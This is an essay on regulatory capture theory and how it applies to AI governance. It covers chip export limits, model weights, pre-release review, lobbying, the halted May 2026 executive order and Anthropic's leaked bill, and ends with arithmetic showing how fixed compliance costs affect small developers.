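# Regulatory Capture in AI Governance and Who Benefits from Access Restrictions

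## What regulatory capture means and how access to AI is restricted

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry it covers or some other narrow group. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that for forty years decided which airlines could fly which routes and what fares they could charge. When Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act in 1938, the country had sixteen "trunk" airlines, which ran scheduled national and international services, according to FindLaw (1998). The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, written while the Board still existed, reports that seventy-nine companies had applied for a trunk certificate since 1950, often to offer new routes at lower fares. The Board granted none, although air travel had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. Eighty-six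 new airlines started in those decades, but without a trunk certificate they could not fly the major interstate routes.

When Congress set up federal airline regulation in 1938, railways still dominated passenger and freight transport, and lawmakers thought the young airline industry needed protection and subsidy to develop. By the 1970s that reason had weakened. In 1975 the Civil Aeronautics Board let charter airlines compete with the regulated carriers and let American Airlines cut fares by up to 45 per cent. The trials went well, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the Board's control of routes and fares (Library of Congress, 2022). *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes the Board as probably the nearest thing to a proven American case of capture, but says that even here, evidence that the airlines' own efforts caused the Board's conduct is elusive.

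Governments and AI developers now limit who may use, sell or publish the most capable AI models, usually citing security. Much like the trunk certificate, these limits let some companies into a market and keep others out. In his Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson compared the airlines' hold on the Board with proposals for federal oversight of AI. He quoted David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", who warned that if the leading developers insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Whether such a charge is fair depends on what capture is and how it happens, and scholars have debated both questions for half a century.

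### Why an industry might want regulation

According to the older, public-interest account, governments regulate because markets sometimes fail, as when a town has only one electricity company and no rival to hold down its prices. Its proponents explain rules that hurt the public as side effects of pursuing some other social goal, or as occasional departures from the system's purpose. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit the Chicago economist George Stigler with undermining this account in a 1971 article, although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

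Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the state to use that power to subsidize it, keep out new rivals, suppress substitute products (such as margarine, which competes with butter) or fix prices. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer limits on new rivals to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of them, while limits on entry keep the gain with existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

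One of Stigler's main examples had a security justification. The United States set a quota on oil imports, officially to secure enough domestic supply for a war. Stigler estimated that this cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. He argued that a tariff would have served defence more economically, because it would also have discouraged foreign oil but sent the extra money to the treasury instead of to the refiners who held import rights. This does not prove that the defence concern was false, but Stigler found that the quota suited its stated goal poorly and that refiners profited as a result.

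He argues that voters put up with such rules because learning about them takes more effort than it is worth. An oil quota takes a little from each consumer and gives a lot to each refiner, so the refiners organise and bring a political party the votes and resources it needs. A representative who turns away ten large industries can expect all ten to back a more obliging successor.

Stigler had some evidence for this. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana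 set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler also tested when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but the results were weaker, and he admitted that over half of the estimates were not statistically significant.

In his oil example, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so an industry can capture its regulator without its biggest members taking most of the gain.

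Still, Stigler overstated his case. An anniversary essay in ProMarket cites his most famous sentence, about industry acquiring regulation, as the main example. Another reassessment in ProMarket (2021) notes that industries have opposed new regulation too often to have acquired all of it, and that the theory does poorly at explaining why regulation begins or ends. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* describes a case the theory could not explain, in which rules made electric utilities charge the same rate to a customer next door to the grid and to one 500 miles away, though it is hard to see how this benefited the utilities.

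The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976. In his model, officials seek political support from both producers and voters. A full monopoly price would lose them the voters who pay it, and a competitive price would win them nothing from the industry, so they settle on a price in between. They may also pass part of the gain to a favoured group of customers, such as those far from the grid. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his later point that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. In the US, companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out of the market. A security restriction on AI could likewise be worth having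 and still enrich the leading companies.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture more strictly than is common. They define it as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". It is not capture if a company profits from a rule by luck, or because a good rule happened to suit it. The industry must have deliberately pushed for the shift, which sets a high standard of proof.

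The definition does not specify what the public interest is, and Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to define it in a way that evidence could prove wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as a standard. This standard is less useful when officials act under an executive order.

Capture also comes in degrees. *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in the same volume, calls capture *strong* if it reduces the net benefit of an otherwise worthwhile regulation below the minimum that makes it worth having, and *weak* if it does not. Suppose that a testing rule for AI models brings benefits of 100 and costs 40, and that the minimum is zero. If lobbying destroys 30 of the benefit, the public is still 30 ahead and should keep the rule while trying to repair it. If lobbying destroys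 70, the public is 10 behind and would do better with no rule or a different one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and that people who find a little capture are too quick to call for repeal.

Stigler was concerned with rules that keep competitors out. Firms can also weaken a rule, block it or stop officials from enforcing it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Their plausible examples include two federal bank regulators that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. They think pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

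Writers on AI disagree about whether to fear weak regulation or regulation that protects large companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed seventeen AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues from the history of earlier technologies that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, since large companies have the most to gain from shaping them and the public's losses are thinly spread. The interviews and the historical pattern are both modest evidence about an industry this new. Both fears could also be justified, because a company can welcome one rule and resist another. Erickson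 sees this in the proposals of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei asked Congress to require outside audits, a fixed cost that a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up, but his essay left out product liability, which Erickson thinks would cost Anthropic more. That gives Anthropic a motive, but Carpenter and Moss would want much more evidence before calling it capture.

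Officials can also use regulatory power for their own political, financial or institutional ends, a practice best called self-serving official control. They may reward allies, punish critics or enlarge an agency. This falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture because no company need have asked for it, and some may be harmed by it. It is capture only in the broad sense that a public power serves a narrow group, in this case the officials. In 2002 the economist Simeon Djankov and his co-authors compared countries' rules on starting a business and concluded that the principal beneficiaries of strict rules "appear to be the politicians and bureaucrats themselves". Carpenter and Moss object that the study allowed for only two kinds of regulation, good and captured, and rested on highly aggregated data. Stigler had earlier guessed that the problem would be worst where one party had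 no serious rivals. He thought competition between parties holds down the price of political favours, and that without it the ruling party would invite requests for protection and charge more for granting them.

### Threats, favours and moral allies

Economists call income above what a competitive market would pay *rent*. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, argues that companies often pay politicians to leave them alone, which he calls rent extraction. Most people who complain about money in politics are thinking of companies that pay politicians to create rent for them, for example by allowing a cartel. To illustrate rent extraction, McChesney supposes that Congress considers a tax of one dollar on every six-pack of beer. The tax would raise the price, cut sales and reduce what brewers earn on plants they have already built, so brewers would pay anything up to that loss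 to prevent it. The tax revenue would go to the treasury, but the brewers' donations go to campaign funds, so a politician may gain more by proposing the tax and then dropping it than by passing it. Legislators' slang for such proposals includes "milker bills" and "juice bills". The Virginia Institute's *Money for Nothing*, a summary of McChesney's earlier book, likens the purchase of favours to bribery and rent extraction to extortion.

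A donation looks the same on paper whether an industry is buying influence or a politician is extracting money, so a list of who paid whom cannot by itself show that an industry has captured anyone. Licences make extraction easier because nobody may operate without the official's consent, and the official can charge for it. McChesney cites Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana convicted of taking payments for riverboat casino licences. Extraction is also easier when the people paying are organised. McChesney notes that politicians cannot bargain with millions of scattered gun owners but can bargain with the National Rifle Association, which has already collected the owners' money. A handful of frontier AI developers would be even easier to bargain with.

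McChesney's evidence doesn't establish the legislators' motives, though. A bill that attracts donations and then dies may have been a threat from the start or a sincere proposal that lost. He also points to statistical work showing that bills have effects even when nothing passes, but that work doesn't establish motive either.

Self-interested companies rarely win protection by openly asking for it, and they need allies with a moral case. Yandle described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they shut down legal sellers. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, his 1999 follow-up, argues that lasting social regulation needs both groups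 because the Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public and the bootleggers supply money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement for free. When courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl, environmentalists celebrated, and so did the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own land to log. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's quarterly earnings were up 81 per cent on the year before.

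The fact that bootleggers profit from a rule doesn't show that the Baptists who support it on principle are wrong. In AI, researchers who sincerely fear that criminals will misuse a published model may back the same limit as a company that would rather not compete with a free product. Yandle advises looking at a rule's details, because bootleggers care more about those than about the principle. They wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would not have helped them. His warning signs include tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for companies already in business, and rules that require a particular technology rather than a result.

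### Where access to AI can be cut off

Access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can be restricted at several points. The earliest is the supply of specialised chips needed to train and run them. A government that requires a licence to export advanced chips, as the United States has done for sales to China, limits access before a model exists.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. A developer may keep the weights secret or publish them, and a government may forbid their publication or export. Most customers don't have the weights and instead send requests to the developer's computers through an app or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a country, a customer or a type of request,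 and can close an account later. It may also give vetted organisations, typically security companies that look for weaknesses in their clients' networks, a new model earlier or with fewer safeguards. Finally, the developer can decide not to release a model at all, or a government can ask to test it before release.

A company that limits its own product is making a business decision, so there is no regulation to capture. Capture becomes a question when a government orders, approves or grants exceptions to the limit, or when the company lobbies to make its practice compulsory for rivals.

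| Layer | Who can impose the limit | Security reason given | Who might gain | Who might lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments, through export licences; chip makers and cloud companies, by refusing a sale | Hostile states and groups cannot train or run powerful models | Developers with a secure supply; chip makers in the countries cut off; officials who grant licences | Chip exporters; foreign developers and users |
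| Model weights | Developers, by keeping them secret; governments, by restricting publication or export | Nobody can recall a copy or keep its safeguards in place | Developers that sell access to closed models | Open-weight rivals; start-ups, researchers and foreign users who build on free models |
| Use through a developer's service | Developers, through terms and account checks; governments, through sanctions or identity rules | The developer can spot misuse and stop it | Rival services in the countries cut off; developers with the staff to run checks | Foreign users; customers who fail a check or value privacy |
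| Tiers of vetted users | Developers; governments that choose or approve the list | Defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools | Approved customers; officials with a say over the list | Competitors of the approved customers; members of the public whose suppliers are not on the list |
| Release | Developers, by waiting; governments, through review before release | Testers can find dangerous abilities in time | Developers with models already on sale; officials who can delay a rival or speed up a friend | The developer that has to wait, above all a small one; the public, if a useful model comes late |

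The public stands to gain at every layer where the restriction prevents real harm. The other gains in the table are possibilities that follow from the theories above, and most of them depend on how officials design the limit. Stigler's oil quotas show how much the design can matter, because the government gave away import rights that were worth money. Early access to a powerful model is also scarce and valuable, so a free place on an approved list is a gift to the company that gets it, even if every company on the list deserves to be there. Control over chips or model releases gives officials something they can withhold, which makes the extortion McChesney describes possible.

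AI is in one respect a harder case than the airlines, because AI companies want different things from their regulators. The trunk carriers all held the same kind of certificate and had much the same reason to oppose new ones. In AI, an export limit reduces a chip maker's sales but may protect a model developer from a foreign competitor. A ban on publishing weights would help a company that sells access to a closed model and could ruin one that gives its model away. Talk of capture by "the AI industry" therefore means little without specifying which companies pushed for the rule and at which layer of the industry.

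## How AI companies influence the rules

An AI company can influence laws and executive orders only through the officials who make them. It may offer these officials a way of seeing the problem, technical knowledge, help with drafting, campaign money or a future job. Most of this is legal, and some of it is useful because few officials know how a frontier model works. Researchers have documented plenty of influence on AI policy but have rarely shown that it changed a rule.

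Wei and colleagues held their seventeen interviews in January and February 2024. They showed each expert a table of channels through which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The experts mentioned six channels most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
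| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote research that officials later rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Share, withhold or distort what only the company knows |
| Status | 7 | Benefit when officials defer to people they see as more expert or successful |
| Media capture | 7 | Shape news coverage that officials read |

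Campaign donations and the movement of people between jobs in industry and government were not among the six channels. But the numbers show how many interviews raised each channel and don't measure its effect on policy. The researchers found some of the experts through their own contacts and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the ranking reflects the views of people outside those companies. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

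In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of influence, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. Two team members labelled each article. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the team had built from its own reading. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team counted 249 instances of these mechanisms and found at least one in 89 of the articles.

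The 89 per cent figure does not apply to AI news as a whole, because the team built its own collection from articles that dealt with capture and filtered the Reuters reports by searching headlines for words such as "antitrust", "rule" and "Musk". Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the team's own articles but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

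Some of the mechanisms also fit the idea of capture only loosely. The most frequent ones included companies disregarding or misreading existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. A company that breaks copyright law may do harm, but it has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to have measured any effect on rules, and their study is most useful as a catalogue of mechanisms to look for.

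### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting influences rules before anyone drafts them. A company describes the problem to officials and often proposes a remedy. An official who adopts the company's description gets a position that is easy to defend in public, and options that don't fit that description drop out of the discussion.

Birhane and colleagues found arguments of this kind in 49 of their 100 articles. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. In eight articles, an appeal to national competitiveness appeared alongside officials repeating the industry's position. Those officials may have come to believe in competitiveness independently, but companies are heard more often than their critics. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 news articles on AI, which found that journalists quoted company representatives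 more than anyone else and that none of the 25 most quoted people or organisations came from civil society.

AI companies can also set the agenda through safety research. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how they use it to steer governments away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards if those abilities reach a certain level. They present the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises, but when a legislature proposes binding rules, they describe the same science as not developed enough to base laws on. Both claims lead to calls for more research into testing, and the voluntary promises stay in place in the meantime.

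In 2023, OpenAI responded to a request for comment by calling the science of evaluating AI risk "nascent" and urging governments to help it mature. A year later, Anthropic commented on SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most advanced models, and said that how new the science was gave "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help finance the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers for work on evaluations. Yew and Judge compare evaluators who depend on the industry to credit-rating agencies, which earned their money from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate those bonds highly.

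Yew and Judge do not argue that safety tests are useless, and their evidence consists mainly of public statements, which cannot establish a motive. Testing for dangerous abilities was immature in 2023, and legislators who wrote that year's tests into law might soon have regretted it. Companies that said it was too early to do so may have been right, even if the argument also served their interests. Continuing to make that argument as the tests improved would be better evidence of bad faith. Anthropic has moved at least partly the other way, since Amodei has asked Congress to require outside audits.

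In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticizes these agreements as a sign that industry expertise was leading government policy. It contrasts them with SB 1047, which large parts of the industry fought even though the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. Much of the industry does seem to have preferred voluntary testing, but a company could sincerely support testing and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

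In one documented case, a rule matched a company's request. Commenting on an early draft of the EU's AI Act, Google asked lawmakers to "make clear that open-source software is out of scope". The final Act exempts free and open-source systems, except in certain cases such as high-risk uses. The match doesn't prove that the request caused the exemption, because lawmakers may have had their own reasons for wanting one.

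### Lobbying and campaign money

A lobbyist gives officials arguments, suggested wording and warnings about what a rule would cost. The officials save time, and the company may gain an exemption, a higher compliance threshold or a delay. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite.

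An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies tried to weaken the AI Act by seeking a broad definition of open source and a higher threshold of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Changing a threshold like this can exempt a company from a rule entirely, and few people outside the industry would notice. Another expert described efforts to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them.

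Birhane and colleagues report that companies took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that its protections for human rights grew weaker with each version until they were optional. This is better evidence of influence than a count of lobbyists because the text itself changed, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the companies and how much to governments that wanted a lighter code anyway.

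Campaign money works less directly, by helping a politician win or keep office in the hope of a hearing or a friendlier legislature. Birhane and colleagues report that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million in support of Donald Trump, and that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg have since pledged tens of millions of dollars to political committees that promote "industry-friendly policies".

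A donation by one executive can be a poor guide to what the company wants. Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was seeking AI regulation in the states while Brockman was backing industry-friendly candidates. People with knowledge of the matter said the White House had approved OpenAI's effort, although Trump had earlier signed an order threatening states that passed AI rules he did not want. If so, officials had let one company pursue rules that they discouraged elsewhere. They could withdraw that favour, which would give OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with them. As McChesney's beer tax illustrates, a company may also pay politicians to be left alone.

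Voters can outweigh donors. After Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, the White House cancelled a tech panel that included Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. In *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, Rowe (2026) connected the decision with the changed political landscape. In Peltzman's model, officials balance an industry's support against that of voters. The public's dislike of AI had apparently made it politically riskier for officials to associate with the industry. However, cancelling an event is a much smaller step than changing a rule.

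In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to gain political power as they grow, and to lobby against any government that tries to restrain AI development. He warns that they may also use their own models to sway public opinion, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics. Still, he considers company influence reversible, whereas he thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

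### Technical information

Officials need facts that only developers have, such as what an unreleased model can do or how customers misuse one already on sale. By sharing them, a developer does work that an agency may be unable to do itself. But the developer chooses what to share, so the rule may be based on the tests, definitions and cost estimates that suit the developer best. A company can also influence a rule by sending an agency more technical material than its staff can sort through, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture.

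Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments. Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from the public and consider them. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, duplicates and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared these across types of organisation, adjusting for comment length.

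Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

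Tran and colleagues also found that businesses did not stand out for citing their own work, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Over half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64 per cent of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

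These results make it less likely that companies are swamping agencies with evidence in public comments. They are weaker evidence about influence through information in general, because a company can report its own test results without citing anything, and can do so in a private meeting instead of a public comment. Tran and colleagues also could not measure the effect on regulators, because many of the proposals and requests had not led to a rule.

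Studies of other industries have found mixed evidence on whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a comment, especially one from a well-resourced group, and then rejected it. Love thinks they do this to protect the rule in court. An agency's mention of a company when explaining a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it asked for.

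### Jobs and personal access

A company that hires a former official gets someone who knows how the agency works and whom to call. The official gets a salary, and colleagues still in office may be more lenient if they hope for a similar job. People also move from industry into government and bring the industry's outlook with them. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of this "revolving door" in the articles they examined, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. For example, Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs and later became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. Four of the ten cases involved officials who owned a stake in a company while in office. The count does not show whether any of these people made a decision that favoured a company.

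AI executives can influence policy through personal access, without offering officials jobs. A chief executive who can speak to the president can give him an opinion and sometimes a draft policy. The president gets a quick answer from someone he considers successful, and policy can change before anyone who disagrees has heard about it.

In September 2026, at a state dinner for the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg reportedly pitched an AI accord to be signed at the White House, and later drafted it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) also traces the idea to the dinner, citing one unnamed source. If these reports are right, the head of one company wrote commitments for his competitors, and Microsoft and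 Amazon presumably disliked the terms.

### The call that stopped the May 2026 order

In May 2026 a telephone call helped to stop an executive order on the day Trump was due to sign it. His administration had prepared the order partly in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software security flaws by itself. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft, most of which dealt with the government's own defences. The draft would have required the federal cybersecurity agency to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian networks, and it would have expanded the hiring of cybersecurity staff. It would also have created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for agencies and companies to work together on finding and fixing software flaws.

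The controversial part was a voluntary review of new models. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would help set the threshold with classified tests. The developer could then give the government and selected "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before public release, so they could find and repair weaknesses first. The draft stated that nothing in this section authorised a compulsory licence or permit.

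The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI safety order on May 21. Trump called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. David Sacks, his former AI "czar", had phoned him that morning without telling White House staff. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had at first signalled he could accept it. Late on the evening before the ceremony, he began to warn that the order's voluntary review could become compulsory in practice and that a future administration might abuse it. He also feared that it would slow American developers down and help China. Trump gave reporters a similar reason, saying that he did not want to endanger America's lead, according to Binkley and O'Brien (2026) in *Trump says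 he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that their calls helped persuade him, but both men's camps dispute this. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Semafor's sources nevertheless credited Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, and said they succeeded because they had the support of officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office who already wanted faster AI development. One of Axios' sources thought Trump declined mainly because he "just hates regulation". The timing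 and the accounts of several officials make a strong case that Sacks's call mattered, but Trump may already have been inclined not to sign.

OpenAI supported the order, while other AI companies wanted to cut the review window from 90 days to 14. One industry source asked why the Treasury should lead the work on security flaws when two other agencies usually do it, and whether a developer in the review could still share its model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. Outside the industry, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign. Only days earlier, the president's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked for mandatory testing.

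Trump signed an order in June with a window of up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). That is much closer to the 14 days some companies had wanted than to the original 90. The change is consistent with company pressure, but it doesn't show whose arguments persuaded the officials who redrafted the order.

To call this capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, we would have to show that the industry meant to stop the order and that the public lost by it. Sacks is a venture capitalist who voiced concerns that some in the industry shared, but OpenAI's support for the order makes it hard to say that the industry had a single aim. On the public's loss, Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order was about as mild as a federal measure could be and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They argue that without it, the government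 would still get early access to models, but through private arrangements with no settled rules, and that a White House under pressure after a serious AI-driven attack might improvise something much harsher.

They also concede several of the other side's points. A developer that joined the review would release its models later than one that didn't. The government's testing centre might not have enough staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models within three months. Officials who helped to choose the trusted partners could favour some companies over others, and a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. So Sacks's objection had some merit, and like Yandle's Baptists, he could have held it sincerely while companies profited from it. The way he raised it is harder to defend, because he did so in a private call and the order's supporters had no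 chance to answer before the president decided.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

A company can also write the rule it wants and look for legislators to adopt it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an article in The Next Web that month, described the main provisions. People who evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

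Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Each of these provisions would help Anthropic, but there is also a public-interest argument for each. Without licences, more evaluators could enter the market and officials could not keep out the ones they disliked, but officials also could not turn away an evaluator that was incompetent or too close to a developer. Overriding state laws would spare companies from requirements that differ from state to state, but it would also stop some states from going further than Congress. The court test would make it hard to stop a model whose dangers were serious but uncertain, as they may usually be before a release. But an official who has to convince a judge cannot easily use the threat of a ban to extract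 money or obedience from a developer, a risk that McChesney's theory suggests.

Whether Anthropic was pushing for stricter or weaker rules depends on what its proposal is compared with. A power to block a model, even through a court, is stricter than the voluntary review that Trump signed in June. The bill that safety advocates preferred would have been stricter still. A developer that expects Congress to act has good reason to propose a milder bill before legislators settle on a tougher one, and it may also believe the milder bill is better. The leaked draft shows what Anthropic asked for, not whether Congress granted any of it. The draft's publication let critics object while the company could still change the wording.

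## How licences, compliance costs and joint standards protect established developers

A developer can profit from a rule it must obey if the rule costs its rivals more. Critics of Anthropic think this is why the company asks for regulation. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, and so removes competition from start-ups and open-weight developers. Amodei replied in an August 2026 post on X that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the frontier companies down and help smaller ones. The two men disagree about who bears the cost of a rule, and simple arithmetic can settle part of that disagreement.

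### How a fixed cost keeps small firms out

Some compliance costs, such as a fee for each customer, grow with a company. The barrier to new developers comes from costs that hardly change with a company's size. An outside audit, a written safety plan or a test for dangerous abilities costs much the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

A hypothetical rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of revenue from a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 25 per cent from one with $20 million. If both would otherwise keep 10 per cent of their revenue as profit, the large developer's profit would fall from $5 billion to $4.995 billion, while the small one would go from a $2 million profit to a $3 million loss. At that margin, a developer needs $50 million in revenue to cover the cost of the rule.

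The rule also discourages people from starting new companies. Investors in a start-up now have to find an extra $5 million for every year until it grows, and some will put their money elsewhere. This harm is hard to measure, partly because nobody can count the firms that were never founded. Small firms already in the market may close or sell themselves to a larger one.

A fixed cost raises prices by keeping out rivals that could undercut the large developer. It gives that developer no direct reason to charge more, because serving one more customer costs the same as before. Customers also lose choice, since one of the excluded firms might have built a model for a small language or a specialised trade.

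The burden is even less equal if the established company already does what the rule requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the frontier-AI bill that Illinois passed in 2026. According to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, Anthropic compared the bill's requirements to the safety tests that leading companies already run voluntarily. Complying may cost those companies almost nothing extra. Delays also favour established companies. Sacks predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and a company with other models on sale still earns money while it waits, but a start-up with a single product doesn't.

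However, $5 million is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, since the computing for one large training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because the best models need so much computing. If he is right, a moderate compliance cost would keep out few companies that could otherwise reach the frontier. It would do more damage to companies that build smaller models or adapt existing ones, if the rule covers them.

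Legislators can use a compliance threshold to exempt those companies. The table shows the invented rule with a threshold added, so only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to comply.

| Revenue | Profit with no rule | Profit if the rule covers everyone | Profit if the rule starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | Loss of $3 million | $2 million |
| $499 million | $49.9 million | $44.9 million | $49.9 million |
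| $501 million | $50.1 million | $45.1 million | $45.1 million |
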